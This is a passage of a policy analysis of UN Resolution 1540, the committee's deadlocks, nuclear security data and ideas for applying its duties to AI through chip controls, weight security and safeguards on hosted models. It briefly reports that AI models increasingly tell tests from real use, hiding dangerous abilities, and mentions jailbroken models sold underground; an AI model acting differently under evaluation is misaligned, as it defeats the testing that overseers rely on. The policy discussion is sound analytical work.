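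Any member of the committee can block an activity that the experts propose. Each proposal goes to all the members and passes only if nobody objects, so one member can stop an expert from travelling outside New York without persuading any of the others.

In the UN's summary, Russia's delegate did not answer the individual examples but defended the principle. Russia argued that the resolution places heavy obligations on national authorities, and that other states must not use it as a pretext for interfering in their internal affairs. It considered it unacceptable to give the committee functions of "control and oversight", and objected to the artificial introduction of other topics, including counter-terrorism, sanctions, digital development and information security. In 2004, Russia expected the committee to analyse national reports. Its position has since moved a good way towards Pakistan's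 narrower view of the committee's role.

At the same meeting, Algeria's delegate said that rapid technological progress, including in AI, had intensified the threat of such weapons reaching non-state actors. South Korea asked the committee to consider whether its matrix template, last revised in 2017, still dealt adequately with new technology. Given its objection to digital topics, Russia would probably oppose a proposal to take up AI inside the existing committee, whatever the proposal's merits.

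The United States accused China of preventing consensus on the 2025 programme by spreading a "false narrative" about how export controls affect ordinary trade. China's delegate took the floor a second time to reject this. In its main speech, China had called for a fair and non-discriminatory export control system and an end to restrictions that keep developing countries from peaceful uses of technology. Pakistan made a similar point, warning that groups of exporting states must not become cartels. Exporting states have long said their controls keep dangerous goods from terrorists, while some of the countries that want to buy the goods suspect them of protecting a commercial lead.

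The committee kept working, though less well. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council, says that the committee took part in 26 outreach events during 2025. In October it held an open meeting at which 42 states and nine organisations spoke. In December it agreed on how to conduct the resolution's review, which is due by the end of 2027, and officials from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Panama City for their region's first training course since 2016.

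By March 2026, the committee had adopted a programme of work for February 2026 to January 2027, which Britain had submitted under the no-objection procedure. But only six of the nine experts were in post, and the three vacancies were still under consideration. The United States still wanted the committee to supervise the experts less, while Russia wanted it to direct them strictly. At a Council briefing in November 2025, the United States had again complained that one member's opposition was keeping the experts from regional meetings.

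It is hard to say how much less safe the world becomes when an expert misses a conference. The experts help governments write laws and find money and training, rather than catching smugglers themselves. A country with few lawyers may depend on that help. The harm is likely to be slow and to fall mainly on the states that were furthest behind.

### How the Iran dispute left the committee without a chair

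The committee's other problem in March 2026 was that it had no chair, for a reason that had nothing to do with Resolution 1540.

Elected members normally chair the Security Council's subsidiary bodies, most of which are committees that oversee sanctions on a particular country or group. Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026) explains that the elected members, including those about to join, agree on a list of chairs among themselves and send it to the permanent five for approval. Governments treat the list as a package, so no appointment is final until all of them are. In 2025 agreement took until 29 May, which may partly account for the 1540 Committee's slow year.

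The first dispute over the list for 2026 began when the United States opposed Colombia as chair of the Haiti sanctions committee, while the two countries' presidents were feuding. Colombia gave up the post in December 2025, and several members expected a deal within weeks, but a harder dispute then emerged over the committee on Iran.

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council suspended its sanctions. The agreement included a "snapback", a procedure for restoring the sanctions if Iran broke its promises. France, Germany and Britain triggered it in 2025. They and the United States hold that this restored the sanctions and the body that oversees them, known as the 1737 Committee after the resolution that created it. China and Russia say that the trigger was invalid and that all UN sanctions on Iran ended for good on 18 October 2025, when the agreement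 was due to expire.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether the 1737 Committee exists. China and Russia would not approve a list of committee chairs that included one for it, while the Western permanent members and their supporters insisted on including one. The same list covered the chairs of the 1540 Committee and the committees for Libya, Yemen and South Sudan. Security Council Report mentions no objection to any candidate for the 1540 post.

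From late March Colombia hosted talks and devised a workaround. Council members would agree informally on a chair for the 1737 Committee, which would then meet to make the appointment. Afterwards the Council would publish a list of all the other chairs, without mentioning Iran. The Western permanent members accepted, although they had strongly opposed separating the Iran post from the rest. China and Russia were uncomfortable with the plan because it required a committee they do not recognise to meet. The United States and Israel had also been at war with Iran since beginning strikes on 28 February, and some diplomats thought that only a political settlement of that conflict would unblock the appointments.

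Under the Council's stopgap for such delays, its president takes over the chairs' duties if members have not agreed on chairs by 1 January. But the presidency changes hands every month, and a president cannot properly run both the Council and all its committees. Presidents have done the urgent tasks and left much of the rest. Some members apparently preferred this, thinking that normally working committees would reduce the pressure for a deal on chairs. The American ambassador, as president for March, delivered the 1540 Committee's annual report in place of the missing chair.

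Even the committee that handles sanctions on al-Qaeda and Islamic State had to rely on this arrangement, although no permanent member supports either group. The Council customarily agrees on all the committee chairs at once, so a dispute about Iran affected this committee too.

In August the ten elected members described the delay as "institutionally, politically, and operationally untenable", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council* (2026). The delay was already the longest since the Council began recording these appointments in 1979. At the same debate, the head of Security Council Report proposed letting uncontested appointments go ahead while members argued about the others. If the 1540 post is uncontested, as it appears to be, the committee would then get a chair at once. The change would also take away some governments' bargaining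 power, which may be why the Council has not adopted it.

The elected members did not say in public who was to blame. But Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, told Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, that Russia, "with implicit support from China", was retaliating against the rest of the Council for restoring the sanctions on Iran. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, accused Western members of refusing to reconsider outdated sanctions, which he called a "favourite instrument of foreign policy pressure". The two accounts are compatible, because Russia may sincerely think the sanctions unlawful and still be using the chairs to retaliate against other members for restoring them.

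The dispute sharpened on 17 September, when Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring the Iran sanctions. The vote was eleven in favour, with two abstentions, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Two weeks later the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, Massoud reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). No report of a deal on the chairs had appeared by early December. On 5 December the outgoing UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the Council "paralysed" when explaining why it had also failed to choose his successor, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026).

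The September veto matters for the 1540 Committee because its experts also depend on a mandate that expires, in November 2032. Russia and China have not threatened to end that mandate, and both voted to renew it during a war. Appointing committee chairs is the more immediate worry. Council members are supposed to agree by 1 October on the posts for the following year, but by August the incoming members had been unable to start negotiating over 2027. If that year also starts without a chair, the 1540 Committee will have to prepare its review of every state's compliance under a Council president who is replaced each month.

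## How far states have carried out the resolution, and with what effect

The review that the 1540 Committee must finish by December 2027 will draw mainly on its matrices, the tables of what each state has done. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that work on updating them had begun by March 2026 and that the committee asked governments to send new information by the end of May. The previous review, which ended in 2022, found that states had recorded most of the required bans, but only about half of the border and export controls and even fewer of the measures for securing dangerous materials.

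### How the committee keeps its records

The experts draft each matrix from the state's own report, adding other official information such as what the state has told international organisations. The state then comments on the draft, and the committee publishes the final version only if the state agrees, as the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* explains. The evidence about each state therefore comes almost entirely from its own government. The committee warns that the matrices are "not a tool for measuring compliance".

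If a country's penal code makes it a crime to possess nerve agents, the experts can put an X in the box, but they cannot tell from the code whether any prosecutor has ever used that provision, or whether customs officers at the main port have the equipment to test a suspicious drum. The experts visit only if the state invites them. Governments may also ask one another to review their controls, but only seven such peer reviews had taken place by March 2023, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023).

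A matrix can also understate what happens in practice, because it lists only what governments do. The logistics company DHL told UN officials in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and European sanctions lists. DHL operates in more than 220 countries and territories, some of which probably have weaker export controls than the company does.

Ahlström records that only 59 of the 191 UN members met the October 2004 deadline for reporting, and that 62 had still not reported by April 2006. More than half of those 62 were in Africa, and many others were small Pacific states. The states that had reported accounted for the overwhelming majority of trade in the relevant goods.

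By August 2025, 185 states had sent a first report and eight had not. Those totals were the same in March 2023, so the remaining eight have not responded to several years of encouragement. The number of states with a national contact point, an official who deals with the committee, rose from 142 in March 2023 to 157 in March 2026. But having a contact point may not mean much. The Stimson Center describes a 2020 survey that reached the contact points of 105 of the 123 states that had them and received only 34 replies. Many of these officials had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their role.

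Fewer governments have written a plan for filling their gaps. Security Council Report (2025) says that 39 states had submitted 48 plans by October 2025. A UN press summary from that August gives the number of states as 48, apparently because it counted plans as states. The committee's chair told the Council that month that the committee had taken up 33 requests for assistance from 24 states, which is a small number given how many boxes are blank. Governments have to know what they lack before they can ask for it, and the least prepared may have nobody assigned to find out.

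### What the 2022 figures show

For the 2022 review, the committee's background paper counted how many of the possible measures states had on record under each obligation.

| Obligation | Share of possible measures on record |
|---|---|
| Paragraph 1: giving non-state actors no support | 79% |
| Paragraph 2: laws that ban private acquisition and use | 77% |
| Paragraph 3(c) and (d): border and export controls | 51% |
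| Paragraph 3(a) and (b): accounting for materials and protecting them | 40% |

The shares were 61% for nuclear weapons, 58% for chemical weapons and 50% for biological weapons. The number of measures on record had risen by about 6% since the 2016 review. At a similar pace, states would need decades to complete the rest.

These percentages refer to measures, not states, so a figure of 40% for securing materials could mean that every country has taken two-fifths of the steps, or that two-fifths of countries have taken all of them and the others none. The actual pattern is somewhere between these extremes, probably with large differences among countries. In 2006 the committee found comprehensive export controls mainly among members of the exporters' groups, most of them rich countries. The average also gives a country with a large chemical industry about the same weight as one with hardly any,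 so it is a poor measure of how much of the world's dangerous material is under control.

The high figure for paragraph 1 also deserves some caution, because the paragraph only forbids governments to help non-state actors, and a government can comply by doing nothing. In 2006 the committee assumed that states which had joined the weapons treaties would soon be able to report on this duty. Ahlström called that assumption too sweeping because most of the treaties' provisions do not deal with non-state actors.

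### Why bans are easier than controls

A parliament can ban nerve agents in private hands with one vote. Many had done so before the resolution because the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it, and others can copy a model law. Controls on materials, however, cost money every year, because the state has to pay inspectors to visit stores and check inventories, and licensing staff who know why a particular alloy or valve matters.

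These tasks also fall to many parts of a government. Costa Rica's April 2026 workshop on its national plan had more than 40 participants from nearly 20 ministries and institutions. It was the second workshop since August 2025, and the country was still writing the plan.

The committee's 2006 findings, which Ahlström summarises, show that far fewer states had met the more practical duties. Of the 129 states that had reported, 80 had some export controls on relevant goods and 69 had penalties for breaking them. Only 16 controlled the financing of such exports, and nine controlled transport services. The committee also worried that many states lacked the equipment or technical capacity for full border controls. Some of the measures that states reported for securing materials were workplace health or environmental laws, which may not require a chemical store to be guarded.

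Poor countries have little reason to make carrying out the resolution a priority, because the country that searches the containers bears the cost, while the attack it prevents would probably have happened elsewhere. Ahlström thought the requirements could seem "totally unrealistic" to many developing countries. The Stimson Center adds that the Group of Experts has no mandate to approach a state without being asked, or to advise it on which gaps to close first. Priorities therefore depend on what the government already cares about and what help is available. The center suggests offering assistance that also brings clear development benefits. Port scanners, for example, can detect smuggled cigarettes as well as centrifuge parts, so a finance ministry may pay for them.

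The committee has been slow to explain what good controls are. In 2011 the Council asked it to consider writing a technical guide that states could use voluntarily. The committee has now published its first such guide, on export controls, and in March 2026 the United States described it to the Council as a milestone.

International organisations with their own staff seem to help states carry out the resolution. Ahlström largely credits the relatively good record on chemical weapons in 2006 to a campaign by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to get its members to pass the necessary laws. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does similar work on nuclear materials. The biological convention has no comparable organisation, which may partly explain why biological weapons have the lowest figure. Pathogens are also harder to account for than uranium, since hospitals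 and universities hold many of them and a small sample can be grown into a large one.

Poverty does not explain all of the gaps. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American organisation that publishes an index of nuclear security, assessed the 50 countries and areas, many of them wealthy, that have nuclear facilities or material usable in weapons. Only 26 require employees at nuclear facilities to report suspicious behaviour, and only 12 require a yearly cybersecurity assessment. NTI says that insiders played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage. In 2014, sabotage at the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium shut down a reactor and caused about €30 million of damage. A seven-year investigation confirmed that an insider was responsible but did not find enough evidence to charge anyone.

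### Whether the resolution changed national laws

Many countries have passed export-control laws since 2004, and some of these laws cite the resolution, including the Philippines' Strategic Trade Management Act of 2015. Six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations now have such laws, according to UNODA, but five still lack them more than twenty years after the Council made export controls compulsory.

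It is hard to tell how many of these laws the resolution caused, because it bound every country on the same day, leaving no exempt countries to compare with the rest. Some countries also faced other pressures to pass them. In Malaysia, where a factory had made the centrifuge parts found on the *BBC China*, the lower house passed a Strategic Trade Act in April 2010. The Khan affair had embarrassed the country, the United States had pressed it for years to tighten its controls, and its prime minister was about to attend a nuclear security summit in Washington. The resolution legally required Malaysia to act and outlined what to enact. Malaysia might have passed a similar law without it, though perhaps later and with a narrower scope.

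Passing the law is also only part of carrying out the resolution. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, officials repeatedly said that an export-control system can no longer be judged by its licensing procedures and control lists alone. They also wanted to know how early a system detects risks and how thoroughly institutions follow their own compliance rules.

### Islamic State's chemical weapons

The clearest failure since 2004 is the use of chemical weapons by Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. The group made sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs, and also attacked people with chlorine, a common industrial chemical. Joint investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded in 2016 that it had used sulfur mustard in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015, and in 2017 that it had done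 so again at Umm Hawsh in September 2016. IHS Conflict Monitor, a commercial research service, counted at least 52 chemical attacks by the group in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and November 2016.

Resolution 1540 depends on governments that control their own territory. Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, including a university with chemistry laboratories, and held the city for about three years. Iraq still had a legal duty to prevent non-state groups from making chemical weapons there, but its police could not enter. The Syrian government could not be relied on to enforce the resolution in any case, since investigators found that it had used chlorine and sarin itself. Neighbouring countries could try to stop supplies at the border, but a group that governs a large city can take many industrial chemicals from local warehouses.

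Islamic State killed far more people with guns and ordinary explosives than with chemicals, and investigators have not found that it made sarin, which Aum Shinrikyo made in peacetime Japan. Export controls may have contributed by making the right ingredients and equipment harder to get. But Islamic State was also fighting a war, in which an American-led coalition bombed its workshops and, in early 2016, American forces captured one of its leading weapons makers. Aum's engineers, by contrast, had worked for years with little interference.

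### What nuclear trafficking data can show

No non-state actor is known to have built or used a nuclear weapon, either before the resolution was adopted in 2004 or since, so comparing the two periods cannot show whether it had any effect. Researchers who want a more sensitive measure usually study smuggling.

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material escaped official control. These range from attempted sales of uranium to medical equipment thrown away with scrap metal. The 145 participating countries reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The IAEA considers that 359 of these, nearly 8%, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. It found no such connection in 68% of cases and could not determine the intent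 in the remaining 24%. About 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium.

There are few serious cases each year. In 2023, six of the 168 incidents were confirmed or likely to involve trafficking or malicious use, according to BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024). The IAEA describes most traffickers as opportunists with few resources and little technical skill, though a few cases in the past decade appeared better organised and involved people with a record of similar crimes.

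Incidents with nuclear material have also declined over the long term, but the timing makes it hard to credit the resolution. Most seizures of material that could be used in a weapon have involved only grams. The last one measured in kilograms was in 1994, ten years before the Council voted, when Czech police found about 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a car in Prague.

A more basic limitation is that the database contains only what governments discover and choose to report. Better detectors can raise the count even as the danger falls, and late reports can also distort it. Environment Africa Magazine (2026) gives 236 reported incidents for 2025 against 147 for 2024, and attributes the rise to retrospective reporting. Smugglers who evade detection do not appear in the database, and the IAEA says the number of successful sales is unknown.

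The figures are more useful for showing where protection is weak. Nuclear Engineering International reports that almost 55% of 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993 happened during authorised transport, and that the share rose to nearly 70% in the past decade. In more than 59% of the transport cases, or roughly 240, the material is still missing. Most lost or stolen material comes from industrial and medical equipment and could not fuel a nuclear explosion, though some could contaminate a street.

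### Why nobody can measure the attacks that did not happen

The best alternative explanation for the absence of nuclear terrorism is that the ingredients are extremely hard to make. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enriching uranium takes a large plant of centrifuges or similar equipment, and producing plutonium takes a reactor and a way to process its fuel. Only governments have managed either on the necessary scale. A terrorist group would have to steal the material or buy it from someone who had stolen it, and states can concentrate guards at a limited number of sites. AI has no single ingredient that is as scarce and easy to guard.

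Several other efforts addressed the same danger. In the 1990s the United States began paying for fences, locks and inventories at nuclear sites in the former Soviet Union. In 2005 the parties to the convention on the physical protection of nuclear material agreed to extend it to material used or stored within a country. Armies and intelligence services killed or captured many of al-Qaeda's leaders. Any of these may have mattered more than Resolution 1540, and terrorists may have preferred weapons that were easier to get.

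The resolution probably reduced the risk somewhat, because police and customs officers in countries that passed the required laws have legal grounds to act before an attack. There is no good estimate of how many plots this has stopped.

### Removing the uranium

Some of the most tangible progress came from projects outside the 1540 Committee. During the Cold War, the nuclear powers supplied other countries with small reactors for research and training, many of which ran on highly enriched uranium. Engineers can often convert these reactors to low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb, and return the old fuel to the supplier. The US National Nuclear Security Administration says it has removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium worldwide.

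In 2018 China, Russia and the United States worked together to remove about one kilogram of highly enriched uranium fuel from a reactor at Ahmadu Bello University in northern Nigeria. China had built the reactor and agreed to take back the fuel, which arrived there in December. The United States led the project and helped to fund it, with support from Britain, Norway and the IAEA, and Russian contractors helped with the transport. Ghana had returned the fuel from a similar Chinese-built reactor in 2017.

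One kilogram is far too little for a bomb. The IAEA's threshold for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the fissile part of the fuel. But a thief could combine material from several places, and jihadist groups were active in northern Nigeria. Removing the fuel from the university also reduced the risk more certainly than a new law would have, because the fuel could no longer be stolen from there.

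The three governments cooperated on this while the United States had poor relations with the other two. Russia had annexed Crimea four years earlier and had since ended most of its nuclear security work with the United States inside Russia. The United States and China had started a trade war that summer. The Nigerian project required little of any of the three, since it did not affect their weapons or domestic reactors, and China got back fuel it had supplied.

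### Stopping ships

The Proliferation Security Initiative tries to fill the gap the Council left when it dropped interdiction from the resolution. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States then released the ship because international law gave no clear basis for keeping the cargo. Ahlström traces the American proposal on interdiction to this incident.

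The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched with ten other countries in May 2003, relies on powers that governments already have. For example, a participant can search a suspicious ship in its own port or let another participant board a ship that flies its flag. The United States also signed boarding agreements with Liberia and Panama, whose flags many of the world's merchant ships fly. More than 100 governments now support the initiative, including Russia, which joined in 2004, but not China.

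The results of the Proliferation Security Initiative are hard to check because governments keep most interceptions secret. American officials have often cited the interception of the *BBC China* as an early success, but they have disagreed about whether the initiative deserves the credit or the countries involved would have stopped the ship anyway. The Stimson Center notes that membership was by invitation, and that many countries neither liked nor adopted the scheme. A smuggler who uses a ship flagged to a non-participating country may avoid interception on the high seas, though not in a participant's port.

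### The Global Initiative and its successor

The United States and Russia also launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which Presidents Bush and Putin announced at the G8 summit in St Petersburg on 15 July 2006, according to NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*. The initiative drew on Resolution 1540 and other agreements. It aimed to help countries prevent, detect and respond to attempts to acquire, move or use nuclear and radioactive materials, and it grew to 89 member countries.

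The United States and Russia founded the Global Initiative and chaired it together, so it depended on their relationship. All of its official activities stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Under Secretary Jenkins Travels to Romania* (2024). NTI (2025) says this happened because the two countries could no longer lead the group jointly. The Council renewed the 1540 Committee in 2022. One difference is that the committee could continue despite disputes between its Russian and American members, though with vacancies and blocked travel, whereas the Global Initiative needed the two countries to organise its work.

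The United States and Romania then set up a replacement, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism. It met in Bucharest from 13 to 15 November 2024, with more than 200 participants from 63 countries and six international organisations (Laili, 2025, *Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism (Global FTPRNT)*). Russia, China and India have not joined. Russia holds the world's largest stock of highly enriched uranium, so its absence matters more than the drop from 89 members to 63 suggests. NTI says the full effect on nuclear security will become clear only with time.

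## What states would have to control to apply the method to AI

Some people who want to extend Resolution 1540 to AI would use it against AI that helps somebody make or deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Others want a new duty, modelled on the resolution, requiring states to keep dangerous AI itself from non-state actors. Either approach would cover a chatbot that helps a terrorist make sarin. An AI system that shuts down a hospital's computers would fall only under the new duty, because the attack involves none of the three kinds of weapon.

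### What the existing resolution already covers

The resolution does not mention AI, but it covers much of the use of AI to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires states to outlaw attempts to make a nerve agent, whatever tools the maker uses, so the law must cover a chemist who follows an AI model's instructions just as it covers one who follows a textbook. States must also outlaw assisting such an attempt, which includes removing a model's safeguards and giving it to a terrorist cell, knowing that the cell wants sarin. Under paragraph 1, a government may not lend the cell a model from a state laboratory.

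Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, adds that an AI system can count as a means of delivery if it is autonomous and designed to deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Dual-use AI seems to fall outside the resolution, according to Punzi, who calls this an important gap and wants the Council to widen the text. That reading fits the definition of means of delivery, but it is too pessimistic about paragraph 3, which covers dual-use technology on a control list. A state that put a toxin-designing model on its own list would have to control it, though other states would have no duty to do the same.

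Export control lists rarely name AI. Kim explains in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for a UN research institute's magazine, that AI usually comes under export controls only when it is combined with something already listed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, controls information required to develop, produce or use any item on its lists. General techniques for spotting anomalies in data are not controlled, but software that uses them to detect faults in equipment for producing controlled materials may need a licence.

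Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* is closer to the idea of a new duty. It looks at AI-enabled weapons in their own right, such as the autonomous drones used in Libya, rather than AI that helps to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nicolini suggests that the Council either amend Resolution 1540 or adopt a separate resolution on new technologies. An amendment would place the new duty under the existing committee and its experts, but also under the consensus rule that has delayed their work.

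### What would count as dangerous AI

A resolution on AI would need to define what it controls, whereas Resolution 1540 did not define a nuclear weapon and did not need to. There are at least three ways to write the AI definition.

A government could list the AI techniques it wants to control. The United States tried something similar in 2020 with a rule on software that analyses satellite and other geographic images. One criterion was that the software used a deep convolutional neural network, a standard method of recognising objects in pictures. Kim reports that companies, including ride-hailing firms, objected that this criterion merely described a widely used technique.

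Lawmakers could instead set a threshold for computing power, measured as the number of operations a developer's chips perform to train a model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer this because officials can measure it before the model exists. One of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. They mention 10²⁵ operations as a level at which closer scrutiny might begin. But they concede that any fixed threshold soon goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations each year. They suggest that regulators lower the threshold whenever tests show that developers have reached a given ability with less computing power.

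The definition could also depend on what a model can do. Xiao Qian takes this approach in an essay in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University collection on the misuse of AI by non-state actors. Xiao would let developers publish models with general reasoning and programming abilities, but restrict models shown to be capable of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or with advanced deception.

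Governments care about a model's capabilities, but these are hard to test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A law based on capability would have to specify what happens after such an inconclusive result. A workable rule might select models for testing by computing power and impose controls based on the test results.

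The definition of a non-state actor would also cause problems. Under Resolution 1540, a company is a non-state actor unless a state has lawfully authorised its activity. This works for nerve agents, which hardly any company has a reason to make. But companies build most of the strongest AI models, so if the Council copied both the definition and the ban, every developer of a model above the threshold would need a government's authorisation.

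Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of licensing developers, because good safety practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They propose that governments test safeguards and make developers presumptively liable for part of the harm if someone misuses their models to cause a disaster. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts apply it only after the harm, whereas Resolution 1540 was meant to let officials act before an attack.

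### Translating the duties

Each of the resolution's duties has a possible counterpart for AI.

| Resolution 1540 | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Paragraph 1: no state support for non-state actors | Governments give them no restricted model weights, computing power or training |
| Paragraph 2: criminal law | Crimes of acquiring or using restricted AI without authority, and of selling or financing it |
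| Paragraph 3(a) and (b): accounting and physical protection | Registers of advanced chips, and protection of model weights against theft |
| Paragraph 3(c) and (d): border and export controls | Export licences for chips, checks on users of hosted models and rented computers, and limits on publishing weights |

The ban on state support would be the easiest to write, but a new text would have to specify whether publishing a model counts as support. A government that hands a restricted model to a militia has plainly supported it. If a state laboratory publishes the same model for researchers everywhere and the militia downloads it, the militia gets just as much from the government without any dealings between them.

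Criminal law could reach the people who sell dangerous AI. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground markets for custom models, hacking services and "jailbroken" models, which have had their safeguards bypassed. Most countries already punish hacking, so the main gain would be that prosecutors could charge a supplier without proving which attack the customer had planned. Export laws treat sellers of reactor vessels similarly. A law against selling dangerous AI would still need an exception for security companies, which use many of the same tools to test their clients' defences.

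### Tracking the chips

Hendrycks and colleagues base their non-proliferation programme on securing chips, model weights and the AI systems that the public uses. They start with chips, which they want governments to treat like enriched uranium. Chips are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and the computing power that goes into a model largely determines its ability. Their paper cites a correlation of more than 95% between computing power and performance on standard tests.

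Under this scheme, anyone who sells a high-end chip applies for a licence that identifies the chip, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they report every resale or move. Inspectors visit data centres to compare the chips with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras monitor the chips between visits. Officials also check that owners have disposed of chips they report as broken or obsolete. If a firm in Singapore bought chips under a valid licence and secretly sent them to China, an inspector would find them missing.

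The chips could do some of the checking. A chip can time signals from several known landmarks to work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in. The manufacturer could program it to shut down if it crosses a forbidden border, or to stop working unless it regularly receives a new cryptographic permission. The manufacturer could also restrict it to connecting with an approved group of chips, which would make a secret cluster harder to assemble. Hendrycks and colleagues propose these features as a supplement to export controls and do not expect them to be perfect.

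Al Ramiah and colleagues add production quotas, a worldwide register of computing hardware and built-in limits on the total number of operations a chip may perform. Their aim is also broader than Resolution 1540's, since they want to be able to stop anyone, including a government, from training a model above the threshold.

An Nvidia H100, an advanced AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need more than 300 years to reach 10²⁵ operations, while 10,000 chips would need about 12 days. Real training takes longer because chips do not always run at full speed. Under these controls, a terrorist cell could hardly buy and power 10,000 registered chips without being noticed.

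But the cell can adapt a model that somebody else has trained instead of training one from scratch. Kim points out that this process, called fine-tuning, requires only data relevant to the new purpose, and therefore less storage and computing power. In one study Kim describes, researchers took a surveillance system trained on ordinary daytime images and adapted it to detect people at night, using only infrared pictures. Someone could adapt a civilian drone's object-detection software to find military targets in much the same way.

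Chip controls would therefore mainly restrict developers. They could keep the number of organisations able to train the strongest models small enough for governments to supervise, but they would not stop a small actor from copying a finished model.

### Protecting model weights from theft

States have to prevent the theft of model weights, because the accounting that paragraph 3(a) relies on gives little help afterwards. If a drum of chemicals is stolen, an inventory can show that it is missing, and police can recover it. But a thief who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing. Even if police later seize one copy, there may be others.

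Many of Hendrycks and colleagues' recommendations are ordinary good security. They say companies should use several layers of protection, require more than a password to log in and give access to weights only to employees who need it. Governments should order test break-ins, share what they know about hackers' methods and let companies investigate job applicants more thoroughly than some laws now allow. A company might even announce that its weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not they do, so that a thief could not trust the weights.

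Employees are a particular worry. Some might take bribes to leak the weights, and others might publish them on principle, because they believe that everyone should have unrestricted access to AI, as some people in the industry do.

Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees, but not the best national intelligence services. Security against those services could take years to achieve and would drive away foreign researchers, and Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of research staff at most American AI companies. The lower standard suits a measure aimed only at non-state actors.

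Weights stolen by a state could still reach a small actor if the state passed them on or failed to guard them. Khan's network began with technology that belonged to a state programme. Secrecy alone also has a poor record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes the philosopher Toby Ord's work on how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Ord concludes that key ideas about AI would leak even under comparable security.

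### Checking who uses a hosted model

Customers use the strongest closed models over the internet, while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents. The developer can see requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. This makes a hosted model much easier to control than a chemical that has left the factory.

Hendrycks and colleagues would combine several safeguards. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, check both questions and answers with separate filters, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal activity shows that it is dealing with weapons. Some systems with such protections withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got through. Developers would also verify who their customers are, so a virologist with a legitimate reason could get fuller access while a new anonymous account would keep all the restrictions.

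In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a state can act against a hosted model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to shut off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. A senior official explained the order by saying that the company had responded recklessly to concerns about weaknesses in Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former State Department legal adviser, calls the controls "unprecedented".

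By 27 June the government had eased the restrictions to allow some use of Anthropic's models and was deciding which companies could have them, while OpenAI had agreed to let the government screen users of a new model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks after imposing them, once Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards. Cody argues that the controls were hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

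The episode shows that export law can reach a closed model without an international agreement, but also how clumsy such a control can be. Resolution 1540 distinguishes people by whether a state has authorised their activity. The June order distinguished them by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether somebody is a criminal. The order also cut off American users the government did not want to exclude, including any who relied on the models to defend their own networks.

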